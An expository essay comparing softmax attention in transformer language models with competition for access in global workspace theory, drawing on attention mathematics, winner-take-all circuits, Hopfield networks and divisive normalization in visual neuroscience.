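# Softmax attention as competition for access: how it compares with selection for a global workspace

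## Attention heads and the global workspace: the background

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, for machine translation. It is now the standard architecture for large language models. Its characteristic part is the attention head, which collects information from many places in a text. The head uses a function called softmax to divide a fixed total of weight among those places, so giving more weight to one leaves less for the others.

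Bernard Baars set out global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness, in a 1988 book. He proposed that the brain runs many specialized processes at the same time and outside awareness, and that a content becomes conscious when it wins entry to a small shared store that all these processes can use.

Both descriptions involve candidates competing for a limited resource. How similar they are depends on the details of each, which are easier to establish for the network.

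### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, MIT's lecture notes *Transformers* (2024) explain that "talked" may become two tokens, "talk" and "ed". The model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token's position in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues used vectors of 512 numbers. They also added a signal to each vector to encode its position, because nothing else in their design captured word order.

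In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) draw the network as a row of columns, one over each token. Each column is a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, which they call blocks. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads, and a feedforward part, or MLP. The feedforward part applies the same weights to each position's vector separately, so information passes between positions only through attention.

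What runs up each column is the residual stream. No layer replaces the vector it receives; it computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) writes this update as a plain sum, leaving normalization aside. For position $i$ and a layer with $H$ heads it comes to

$$r_i^{\text{after}} = r_i^{\text{before}} + \left(u_{i,1} + \dots + u_{i,H}\right) + f_i$$

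Here $r_i$ is the residual stream at that position, $u_{i,1}$ to $u_{i,H}$ are the contributions of the heads, and $f_i$ is the output of the feedforward part. The stream at any depth is thus the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that layers write to and read from, and that does no processing of its own. What one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it.

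The residual stream resembles a store shared across layers, but each position has its own stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) indexes every residual state by layer and position, so a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand streams side by side.

At the top of a column, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary and applies a softmax to obtain probabilities for the next token. The attention heads use the same function, but their candidates are positions in the text rather than possible next tokens. The comparison with the workspace concerns the softmax inside the heads.

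### One attention head, step by step

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The pronoun refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". A model that reads from left to right processes "it" before the words that settle the reference, so a useful vector for "it" at that point would draw on both nouns. Attention makes this possible.

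A head begins by multiplying the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which produces three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. When the head updates a token's vector, it compares that token's query with the keys of candidate tokens. A token's value is what it contributes to the result if its key matches the query well.

To update "it", the head compares the query at that position with the key at each available position. It does this by computing their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. A larger dot product means a closer match. The head then divides each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query or key vector, to get the score.

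The division affects how sharply the head selects. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of the two vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d_k$. In their model $d_k$ was 64, which gives a typical size of about 8, and dividing by 8 brings it back to about 1. They suspected that without this division, large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients are extremely small. Networks learn from gradients, so this would impair training.

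The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which yields positive weights that add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers and only three candidates, that the query at "it" gives "chicken" a score of 2, "road" 1.5 and "because" 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48 and 1, and their sum is 12.87. The attention weights are therefore about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

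The head's result is the average of the values under these weights: 57% of the value at "chicken", 35% of the value at "road" and 8% of the value at "because". It is a blend, and even the weakest candidate is in it. For one query, at position $i$, the whole calculation is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

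Here $q_i$ is the query at position $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $j$ receives. A final learned matrix converts the result to the width of the residual stream, and the head adds it to the stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys set the weights, which determine the positions a head reads from. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separable from what the head carries over from those positions, which depends on the values and the output matrix. A large weight on "chicken" therefore doesn't show whether the head has passed on that the word is a noun, that it names an animal, or something else.

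The sums in the formula stop at $i$ because of causal masking. A model learning to predict the next token must not have access to that token in advance, so the mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, always with a weight of 1, while the hundredth can attend to a hundred positions. Some transformers, such as BERT, have no such mask, so every position can attend to every other. Every unmasked position gets a weight above zero. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight, including the largest, falls towards zero as the text grows.

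Each position has a different query in each head, because each head has its own three matrices. The decoder, the half of the original translation model that writes the output, had 6 layers with 8 such heads each. On a text of 100 tokens, those 48 heads compute 4,800 separate sets of attention weights, each of which adds up to one. Nothing in the formula links these sets, so "chicken" can get most of the weight for one query and almost none for the next, or a large weight in one head and a small one in another.

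Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head averages over positions, which blurs what it retrieves and makes it hard for the model to attend to different kinds of information in different places. In their paper, the results of a layer's heads are concatenated and multiplied by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the products. The heads within a layer therefore run in parallel without exchanging information, and their outputs are combined only by addition. Later layers take that sum as input, so what one head selects can affect the queries and keys of heads in those layers.

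### The global workspace

Global workspace theory also starts from many processes running in parallel. University at Buffalo's *Baars (1988) quotes* (2009), which collects passages from Baars's book, describes the workspace as an information exchange through which specialized, unconscious processors in the nervous system interact. Baars likens it to a classroom blackboard and to a television station. Many of these processors "can compete or cooperate for access" to it, and one that gains access can broadcast its information to all the others that can understand it.

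Baars describes control of this system as decentralized. Different specialized processors may take the lead for different jobs, and no central executive assigns the work. The processors still need a common facility for exchanging results, which the workspace provides.

Baars took the idea of a global workspace from computer science, where researchers had built "blackboard" programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Newman describes how such an architecture solves a problem that is too new or too complex for any existing routine. Coalitions of processors compete and cooperate until one dominates the workspace and produces a single unified message. The workspace sends this message back to all the processors, which then compete over the next step under conditions that the message has changed.

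Many processors can work at once, but the workspace holds very little at any moment, so contents have to compete to get in. The theory says that winning content is broadcast, which means it becomes available to planning, memory and speech together instead of staying inside one specialist, such as a module for recognizing faces. The workspace doesn't have to be a particular place in the brain. Baars (2013) later defined it as a functional hub of "binding and propagation" among loosely coupled elements, a role that different structures might fill.

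The theory has rivals, and not all researchers accept it for the human brain, but some have begun to look for something like a workspace in language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, reports a small, changing set of internal representations, called the J-space, that a model is poised to put into words and also uses for flexible reasoning. With the J-space suppressed, the model still produced fluent text and parsed its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

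They are careful about how much of the theory they claim to have found. A transformer has no obviously separate input processors, and the broadcast they document happens in a single pass up through the layers, without the brain's recurrent loops. They did see some competition for access to the J-space, but they say it is unclear whether this resembles the abrupt "ignition" that marks entry to the workspace in the brain. That leaves open what mechanism produces the competition, and attention is an obvious place to look because it divides a fixed total.

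### Two senses of "conscious"

Any comparison between a language model and a theory of consciousness can be misread as a claim that the model has experiences. A distinction drawn by the philosopher Ned Block prevents much of this misreading. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), he argued that the word "consciousness" refers to several different things and that people switch between them without noticing.

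Phenomenal consciousness is experience, such as what it is like to see red or to have a pain. Block admits that he cannot define it without circularity and can only point to examples. He does define access consciousness. A state is access-conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but he does not require all of them, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees, which cannot speak, have access-conscious states. As Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise*, to be poised to do something is, for Block, to be disposed to do it in a certain way, so a content can be accessible even when nobody is reporting it.

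Block's main example is blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field. When made to guess whether a line shown there is vertical or horizontal, these patients may reliably guess right. The information affects what they say, but Block denies that it is access-conscious because they cannot use it as a premise or act on it without prompting. On his definition, information can influence a system's output without being accessed. This fairly demanding standard matters for a network in which every position that a head reads has at least a slight influence on the result.

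Block also argues that either kind of consciousness could occur without the other. He imagines a patient with "superblindsight" who learns to prompt himself, so that knowledge of what is in his blind field pops into his thoughts. The patient would have access to this information without visually experiencing what is there. Block offers this as a conceptual possibility and says he does not know of an actual case. As an example of experience without access, he describes someone deep in conversation who realizes at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it only at noon.

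Not everyone accepts that experience is something more than access, and Block himself calls access a good candidate for those who want to reduce experience to it. Experiments have trouble settling the matter because they rely on people's reports, and a report already requires access. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, Block later took up the problem of distinguishing the neural basis of experience from the machinery behind reports of it.

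The comparison between attention heads and the global workspace concerns only access consciousness. A content is access-conscious because of what its representation does in the system that contains it. We can therefore ask about access in a transformer without taking a position on whether there is anything it is like to be one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is also limited to access consciousness.

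In an attention head, positions compete for shares of one query's weight, whereas in a global workspace, contents compete for entry to a store that serves the whole system. "Selection" and "competition" are natural words for both, but they may or may not describe the same process, so the resemblance still needs an argument.

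## In what sense softmax is a competition

Candidates compete when one candidate's gain is another's loss. Weighing candidates with the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, does not make them compete, because it converts each score separately. It turns the scores 2, 1.5 and 0 that "chicken", "road" and "because" received from the query at "it" into about 0.88, 0.82 and 0.5. A higher score for "chicken" would raise the first number and leave the other two unchanged.

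Softmax links them through the denominator, which contains every candidate's score. Write $s_i$ for the score of candidate $i$ and $p_i$ for its attention weight. The effect of a small change in score $j$ on the weights is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j} = -\,p_i\,p_j \quad (i \neq j), \qquad \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j\,(1 - p_j)$$

All the weights are positive, so the first expression is always negative. Whenever one score rises, its weight rises and all the other weights fall by exactly the same total amount. If the score of "chicken" rises from 2 to 3, its weight goes from 0.574 to 0.786, while "road" falls from 0.348 to 0.175 and "because" from 0.078 to 0.039.

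"Road" and "because" each lose about half their weight, and "road" still has roughly four and a half times the weight of "because". "Chicken" competes with the rest of the pool as a whole. It can't take weight from "road" alone, because any weight it gains comes from all the other words in proportion to their weights.

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels. Scores of 102, 101.5 and 100 give the same weights as 2, 1.5 and 0. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, and they sum to 1 even when every candidate matches the query badly.

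Elfadel and Wyatt, in *The "Softmax" Nonlinearity*, prove that the only small change to the scores that leaves every weight unchanged is raising or lowering them all by the same amount. They also propose a circuit that computes softmax, in which transistors compete for a fixed current from one source. Because currents at a junction must balance, more current through one transistor means less through the others.

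### Temperature and the limit of one winner

How unequal the division is depends on the temperature $T$, the number by which softmax divides the scores before exponentiating them. The ratio between two weights is

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \exp\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{T}\right)$$

The score for "chicken" is 0.5 higher than the score for "road". At temperature 1, "chicken" therefore gets 1.65 times the weight of "road", and at temperature 0.25 it gets 7.4 times the weight. Multiplying all scores by 4 has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25, so a head can also sharpen its attention by learning larger queries and keys.

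| Temperature | "chicken" | "road" | "because" | Entropy | Effective number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.402 | 0.355 | 0.244 | 1.08 | 2.94 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 0.88 | 2.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 0.37 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000000002 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of the leader's weight to any other candidate's grows without limit, and the weights approach 1, 0 and 0. Elfadel and Wyatt state this limit for scores that all differ. If two candidates tie for the lead, each one's weight approaches one half. At very high temperatures, the weights become nearly equal. No temperature above zero gives a losing candidate a weight of exactly zero, although the difference soon stops mattering in practice as the temperature falls.

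The name "softmax" describes this low-temperature limit badly, because the limit marks the position of the largest value, called the argmax, rather than giving the value itself. For 2, 1.5 and 0, the maximum is the number 2, while the argmax is the first position. Bridle chose the name in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* because he saw the function as a differentiable generalization of "winner-take-all", the operation of picking the largest value. Veličković and colleagues say "softargmax" would be the proper term, but they keep "softmax", as nearly everyone does.

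The last two columns of the table measure how decided a contest is. The simplest measure is the largest weight, but it ignores how the remainder is spread. A leader with 0.5 may face a single rival with the other 0.5, or fifty rivals with 0.01 each. Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the attention weights is zero when one candidate has all the weight and reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when $n$ candidates share it equally. Veličković and colleagues use entropy as a proxy for how sharply a head attends.

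The exponential of the entropy is easier to interpret because it gives an effective number of candidates, which is the number of equal shares that would have the same entropy. It is 2 for the leader with one equal rival and about 14 for the leader with fifty small rivals. In the running example it is 2.42 at temperature 1, so the head's result is more mixed than an even blend of two words but less mixed than an even blend of three.

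### A chance of winning or a share in a blend

The weights 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078 can be either the candidates' chances of being the single winner or the proportions in which the candidates are mixed, with no single winner.

The chance reading has a long history in the study of choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about the probability of choosing an item from a set. As *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) summarizes it, that probability depends only on the item's utility relative to the sum of all the utilities in the set. This rule gives softmax when the utilities are the exponentials of the scores. The axiom also explains why "road" and "because" kept their proportions when "chicken" gained, since their odds against each other don't depend on which other candidates are present or how they score.

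Softmax weights are also the probabilities of winning a noisy contest, in which an independent random number is added to each candidate's score and the highest total wins. Each candidate's probability of winning exactly equals its softmax weight if the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, under which a draw falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-t})$. This is the Gumbel-max trick, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training language models, includes a short proof.

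Suppose that candidate $j$ ends up with the total $t$. A rival with score $s_i$ stays below $t$ with probability $\exp(-e^{s_i}e^{-t})$. To get the probability that all rivals stay below $t$, we multiply these terms, which means adding up their exponents, and this is where the sum in the softmax denominator comes from. Weighting by the probability density of $j$'s own total and integrating over every possible $t$ gives

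$$\Pr(j \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_j}\, e^{-t} \exp\left(-e^{-t}\sum_i e^{s_i}\right) dt = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

The temperature sets the size of the noise in this race, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) notes. At a temperature of 0.25, "chicken" wins 88% of the races, and with no noise it wins all of them.

The result depends on the kind of noise. Normally distributed noise does not give Luce's rule, according to *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024). *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023) cites a 1977 proof by Yellott that complete rankings of the candidates follow Luce's proportions only if the noise is Gumbel, with the same scale for each candidate. Softmax weights equal the candidates' chances of winning a contest with that noise, but they are not by themselves evidence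 that a random contest took place.

Elfadel and Wyatt reach the same conclusion from physics. They start with the hard winner-take-all operation and represent each possible outcome as a list with a 1 for the winner and 0s elsewhere. They then let the outcome vary at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. Softmax is the average of these lists, so its values are graded even though each outcome has a single winner.

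An attention head computes the average result of a noisy race without running the race. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value at "chicken" is the vector (1, 0), the value at "road" is (0, 1) and the value at "because" is (0, 0). A noisy race would produce (1, 0) in 57% of runs, (0, 1) in 35% and (0, 0) in the rest. The head outputs (0.574, 0.348) every time, which is the mean of the race's results but not a result that any single run could produce.

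When a language model generates text by sampling, it draws a single token from the probabilities its final softmax produces. If the probability is split between "tired" and "wide", the model outputs one of the two. By contrast, an attention head in the same model that divides its weight between "chicken" and "road" passes on some of both.

The two readings can also both apply to a single method. Nowlan's *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning* treats each data point as the product of one of several random sources. In older competitive learning, only the best-fitting competitor adapted to the point. In Nowlan's "softer" version, all of them adapt, and the probability that the point came from a given competitor becomes that competitor's share of the adaptation.

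The head blends the two contents rather than selecting one, because the content with the lower weight still affects the result. Any change to the value at "road" carries through at 35% of its size, whereas it would make no difference if "chicken" had been selected and "road" rejected. If the two values point in different directions, later layers may be able to separate the contributions again, in which case the head has passed on both contents. If the directions overlap, later layers get a mixture that may match neither. Neither outcome resembles the workspace that Newman describes, where one coalition comes to dominate and a single message goes out.

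The objection weakens as the weights become more extreme. At temperature 0.1, "road" contributes less than 1% of its value, so the head can reasonably be said to have selected "chicken". Veličković and colleagues allow for this by counting an item as expressed in the output only if its weight exceeds some small threshold. Softmax can therefore approximate selection arbitrarily closely, but it doesn't guarantee it, and whoever analyses the head has to choose the threshold. Hard attention and sparsemax remove the need for a threshold because they set some weights to exactly zero.

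### Winner-take-all circuits

Softmax only partly fits the definitions of "soft winner-take-all" used by researchers who study winner-take-all circuits. Many people who describe softmax with that phrase use it more loosely.

Maass (2000), in *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All*, defines a hard winner-take-all gate as one that outputs 1 for the largest input and 0 for all the others. In his soft version, each output is a graded number that reflects the input's rank. He models it on lateral inhibition, in which neurons in the same layer suppress one another. Each competitor with a larger input lowers a candidate's output, and enough of them reduce it to zero. With suitable settings, Maass's formula turns the scores 2, 1.5 and 0 into 1, 0.5 and 0.

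Softmax preserves the ranking too, but its outputs also depend on the gaps between scores. If "chicken" had a score of 200 instead of 2, Maass's gate would still give "road" 0.5, whereas softmax would give it practically nothing. Softmax is therefore the more thorough competition by the test of gain and loss, since raising the top score further in Maass's gate takes nothing from the other words. But it is the weaker one by the test of elimination, since Maass's gate removes the word "because" altogether.

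Elimination is central to the framework Mysore and Kothari propose in *Mechanisms of competitive selection* for how brains choose among stimuli or actions. They describe selection as "symmetry-breaking", in which one option is chosen, the others are temporarily rejected, and only the chosen option has consequences downstream. They also allow for a soft form, in which the losers stay active, but at a level too low to trigger an action or a percept. An attention head has no such threshold, and adds each position's value to the output in proportion to its weight.

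Mysore and Kothari break winner-take-all selection down into six computations. The circuit must compare the options, separate winner from loser sharply even when the two are close, adjust to the general level of the inputs, handle any pair of options, handle more than two at once, and produce exactly one winner. Softmax clearly compares the options, and it can handle any pair and any number of them. It also adjusts to the general level of the inputs, because its output depends only on the differences between scores. Mysore and Kothari illustrate this adjustment with a circuit that must pick the first option both when the strengths are 9 and 5 and when they are 20 and 13. If these strengths are used as softmax scores at temperature 1, the first option gets a weight of 0.98 in the first case and 0.999 in the second.

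Softmax is worse than a winner-take-all circuit at separating close options. Scores of 10 and 8 give the leader a weight of 0.88, but scores of 10 and 9.9 give it only 0.52, where a winner-take-all circuit should still produce a clear winner. Mysore and Kothari regard comparison and a single winner as essential to every form of selection. By their standard, an attention head meets only the first requirement, because softmax does not produce exactly one winner.

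Circuits also take time to reach a decision. In one of the neural models that Maass describes, the neuron that fires most often inhibits its competitors most strongly, so a small lead grows until the competitors stop firing. An attention head computes its weights in one pass, so a lead has no time to grow in this way.

The lack of dynamics may matter less than it seems to. Maass treats winner-take-all modules as "black boxes" and models only how their outputs depend on their inputs, even though the physical versions usually have lateral connections inside. Elfadel and Wyatt's transistors do settle physically, and they settle on softmax. If the same function can be computed by settling or directly, the lack of dynamics alone can't disqualify a head as a competition, and the shape of its output is the more serious problem.

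The two systems differ more deeply in what happens to the losing candidates. If the competing neurons themselves carry the contents, silencing a neuron makes its content unavailable. In an attention head, the competition produces only a set of weights, and the candidates' keys and values are stored separately. When "road" gets a weight of 0.35 from the query at "it", it contributes less to what that head reads at "it", but its key, its value and the residual stream at its position don't change. Other queries and other heads can still give "road" nearly all of their weight. Divisive normalization, which scales neural responses down by their pooled activity without necessarily silencing any of them, may be a closer biological analogue of the softmax denominator.

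### Attention as one step of memory retrieval

Work on associative memory offers a reply to the complaint that a head only blends. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from a partial or noisy cue. It does this by updating its state repeatedly, and each update lowers a quantity called the energy, until the state stops changing at what is known as a fixed point. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version with continuous values whose update rule is

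$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\beta X^{\top} \xi\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is the current state, the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. If the query is the state, the keys are the patterns and $\beta = 1/\sqrt{d_k}$, this is the attention calculation, except for the matrix that produces the values. On this view, an attention head performs one step of a process that can end at a single pattern.

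Repeated updates can turn a blend into something close to a winner. In an invented example, the stored patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the starting state is (0.6, 0.4), and $\beta$ is 4. The first pattern's share rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.82, 0.93 and 0.97, and settles near 0.98. Its lead at each step increases its lead at the next, much as in a circuit with inhibition. With $\beta$ at 1, the share falls from 0.60 to 0.55, then 0.52, and the state finally settles at an even mixture of the two patterns.

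Ramsauer and colleagues prove that both outcomes occur in general. If a pattern is well separated from the others, there is a fixed point very close to it. If no pattern is well separated, the state moves to roughly the average of all the patterns. There are also intermediate "metastable" states, which average over a group of similar patterns. A pattern's separation is its dot product with itself minus its largest dot product with any other pattern. The error after a single update shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. One update can therefore be enough, which matters because a transformer applies each layer only once.

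But the reply has limits. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) points out that softmax prevents the state from converging exactly to a stored pattern, which is why the example stops at 0.98. The equivalence is also exact only for a simplified head. A real head has value and output matrices as well, and the next layer forms its queries and keys with its own matrices. The model doesn't feed the result back into the same competition, so a lead that is still small after one step won't necessarily grow.

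Ramsauer and colleagues tested whether real heads in BERT models come close to one pattern in their single step. For each head, they counted the smallest number of attention weights that add up to 0.90 and took the median over many texts. The count would be two in the running example at temperature 1. They found most heads in metastable states, averaging over groups of positions. Heads in the lower layers often needed more than half of all positions to reach 0.90. Some heads in the middle layers needed at most one thirty-second of the positions, which is still up to 16 in a text of 512 tokens. BERT is an early model without a causal mask, so these proportions may not carry over to current language models. They do show that a trained network can rely heavily on heads that never come close to selecting a single position.

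## Biased competition and divisive normalization in the brain

Neuroscientists use "attention" to mean the brain's selection of some stimuli over others. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, proposed that the objects in view compete for representation in the brain and for control of behavior, and that this competition favors whatever is relevant to the current task. In their account, called biased competition, attention emerges from many neural mechanisms that each work to resolve competition. The older image of attention as a mental spotlight instead implies a separate mechanism that highlights an item.

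Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, point out that computer models of global workspace theory also work by biased competition. If softmax attention were closely related to biased competition, that would be a reason to take its resemblance to the workspace more seriously.

### Competing for a receptive field

A visual neuron responds to stimuli in only one part of the visual field, its receptive field. Receptive fields get larger along the visual pathway for object recognition. Desimone and Duncan put the typical size of those near the center of gaze at about 0.2 degrees in the first visual area, V1, 3 degrees in area V4, and 25 degrees in the last stage of the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A field of 25 degrees will often contain several objects.

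A neuron's response is ambiguous when several objects fall within its receptive field. If a color-sensitive inferior temporal (IT) neuron added up the light over its whole field, the same response might mean one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. Each extra object reduces the information available about the others, so Desimone and Duncan treat the receptive field as the scarce resource. In an attention head, by contrast, the softmax division imposes the limit, regardless of how much information the output vector could hold.

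Some of the bias in the competition comes from the stimuli themselves, since new objects and objects that differ from those around them have an advantage. The rest comes from what the person is looking for. Desimone and Duncan use the term "attentional template" for a short-term description of the information needed, which can specify a shape, a color or a location. Objects that match the template gain an advantage, so the template is the closest equivalent in their account to a transformer's query. Other objects that resemble the target also match the template and share the advantage, which slows the search, typically by about 50 milliseconds for each added object. A similar problem arises in an attention head when many keys match one query almost equally well.

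### Recordings from single neurons

In an experiment that Desimone and Duncan describe, Moran and Desimone (1985) trained monkeys to judge a target at one location and ignore a distractor at another. When both fell inside the receptive field of a V4 or IT neuron, the target largely determined the response, as though the field had shrunk around the target. When either lay outside the field, attention no longer affected the response. We would expect this if attention resolves competition between stimuli rather than boosting whatever is at the attended location.

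Motter (1993), however, found effects of attention with only one stimulus inside the receptive field, and cueing the target's location suppressed the response to the target almost as often as it increased it. These effects appeared only when many distractors were in view, so Desimone and Duncan suggest that the extra competition may explain them. Other recordings confirmed that attention affects V4 neurons much more when target and distractor share a receptive field.

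Chelazzi and colleagues (1993) tracked this competition over time. A monkey saw a picture, held it in memory during a delay, and then had to look at the matching picture when two appeared together. For each of 22 IT neurons, the experimenters chose one picture that excited the neuron strongly and one that barely did. At first the neurons responded to their preferred picture whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, their responses stayed high if the preferred picture was the target but dropped if it was the distractor, even though it was still in the receptive field. The drop came about 100 milliseconds before the monkey moved its eyes.

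*Competitive Mechanisms Subserve Attention in Macaque Areas V2 and V4* (Reynolds, Chelazzi and Desimone, 1999) describes how a neuron combines two stimuli in its receptive field. Reynolds and colleagues measured each cell's response to one stimulus alone and then to a pair, while the monkey attended elsewhere. Adding the second stimulus typically moved the cell's response towards its response to the second stimulus alone. When the monkey then attended to one stimulus in the pair, the response moved towards the cell's response to that stimulus alone.

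The review *Attention – oscillations and neuropharmacology* describes a V4 cell's response to a pair of stimuli as a weighted average of its responses to each one alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cell fires 60 times a second to its preferred stimulus and 10 times a second to a poor one. With equal weights, it fires 35 times a second to the pair. Adding the poor stimulus to the preferred one therefore lowers the response, even though the poor stimulus slightly excites the cell on its own.

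### The normalization equation

Divisive normalization explains why the cell averages. According to *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex*, the idea came from recordings in the cat's primary visual cortex. A neuron's response is its own excitatory input divided by a factor that reflects the activity of a pool of nearby neurons. In a common form, leaving out a scale factor for the maximum firing rate,

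$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j D_j^{\,n}}$$

Here $R_i$ is the response of neuron $i$, and $D_i$ is its drive, the excitation it receives before the division. The sum runs over the pool, including neuron $i$. The exponent $n$ controls how strongly differences in drive affect the responses, and $\sigma$ is a constant. Researchers vary the details. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields*, for instance, fixes $n$ at 2 in its own model and also gives a version that averages over the pool instead of summing. Averaging changes the size of the responses but not the ratios between them.

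Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, added attention to divisive normalization. They wanted one model to explain effects that had seemed to support rival theories, and they showed that the effect of attention depends on the stimuli and on how widely attention spreads. In the model, as described in *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression*, attention multiplies the excitatory drives before the division, and the multiplied drives also feed the suppressive pool. *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal* notes that the attention signal contains no explicit suppression. Unattended neurons respond less because the boosted drive enlarges the denominator they share, just as raising one score in a softmax lowers the other weights.

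### Softmax as a special case

To get from normalization to softmax, let each drive be the exponential of a score, $D_i = e^{s_i}$, set $n = 1/T$, and set $\sigma = 0$:

$$R_i = \frac{\left(e^{s_i}\right)^{1/T}}{0 + \sum_j \left(e^{s_j}\right)^{1/T}} = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A larger exponent in the brain model therefore corresponds to a lower temperature in softmax. An attention signal that multiplies one drive by 4 corresponds to adding $\ln 4$, about 1.39, to that candidate's score.

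The derivation is exact, but it works for any set of positive drives, because when $\sigma$ is zero, normalizing them gives the softmax of their logarithms. We would learn more about the brain from this identity if a neuron's drive were the exponential of some match between a template and a stimulus, but the normalization equation doesn't require that. A neuron's drive, and therefore its response, can also be exactly zero, unlike a softmax weight.

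The constant $\sigma$ matters more for the comparison. It is called the semi-saturation constant because a lone neuron whose drive equals $\sigma$ responds at half its maximum. When the pool's total drive is large compared with $\sigma$, the constant has little effect and the neurons divide a nearly fixed total, but when all the drives are small, $\sigma$ dominates the denominator and all the responses are small.

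The table below shows the difference, using the scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 that "chicken", "road" and "because" had for the query at "it". In the second column of numbers, all three scores are lowered by 4, so that none of the words matches the query well. Both rows use $n = 1$.

| | Scores 2, 1.5, 0 | Scores −2, −2.5, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax ($\sigma = 0$) | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 (total 1) | 0.574, 0.348, 0.078 (total 1) |
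| Normalization with $\sigma = 5$ | 0.413, 0.251, 0.056 (total 0.72) | 0.026, 0.016, 0.003 (total 0.045) |

"Chicken" gets about 1.65 times as much as "road" in every case. The constant $\sigma$ changes the total but not the ratios. With $\sigma$ above zero, a population of neurons can respond weakly overall even when one neuron responds more than the others, and this signals to the next stage that the input was weak. Standard softmax loses this information about overall strength, although adding a constant to its denominator would restore it.

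### A neuron's average and a head's average

Normalization also yields the weighted average in the recordings. *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* writes the response of one neuron to two stimuli as

$$R_{1,2} = \frac{L_1 + L_2}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \sigma}$$

$L_1$ and $L_2$ are the excitation that the stimuli give the neuron, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the suppression they contribute. If $\sigma$ is small enough to ignore, the first stimulus alone produces $R_1 = L_1/\alpha_1$ and the second alone produces $R_2 = L_2/\alpha_2$. Substituting these gives

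$$R_{1,2} \approx \frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}\,R_1 + \frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}\,R_2$$

In Reynolds and Heeger's scheme, attention to a stimulus multiplies both its excitation and its suppression. If the factor is 4, the cell that fired at 60 to the preferred stimulus, 10 to the poor one and 35 to the pair now fires at 50 to the pair when the monkey attends to the preferred stimulus and at 20 when it attends to the poor one.

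An attention head's output is also a weighted average of the contributions that each candidate would make alone. This weakens one objection to treating a head as a selector, that it only blends. In the invented example, the unattended stimulus still contributes a fifth of the cell's average, and neuroscientists call that selective attention. In this literature, a graded blend is therefore compatible with selection, at least in single V4 neurons.

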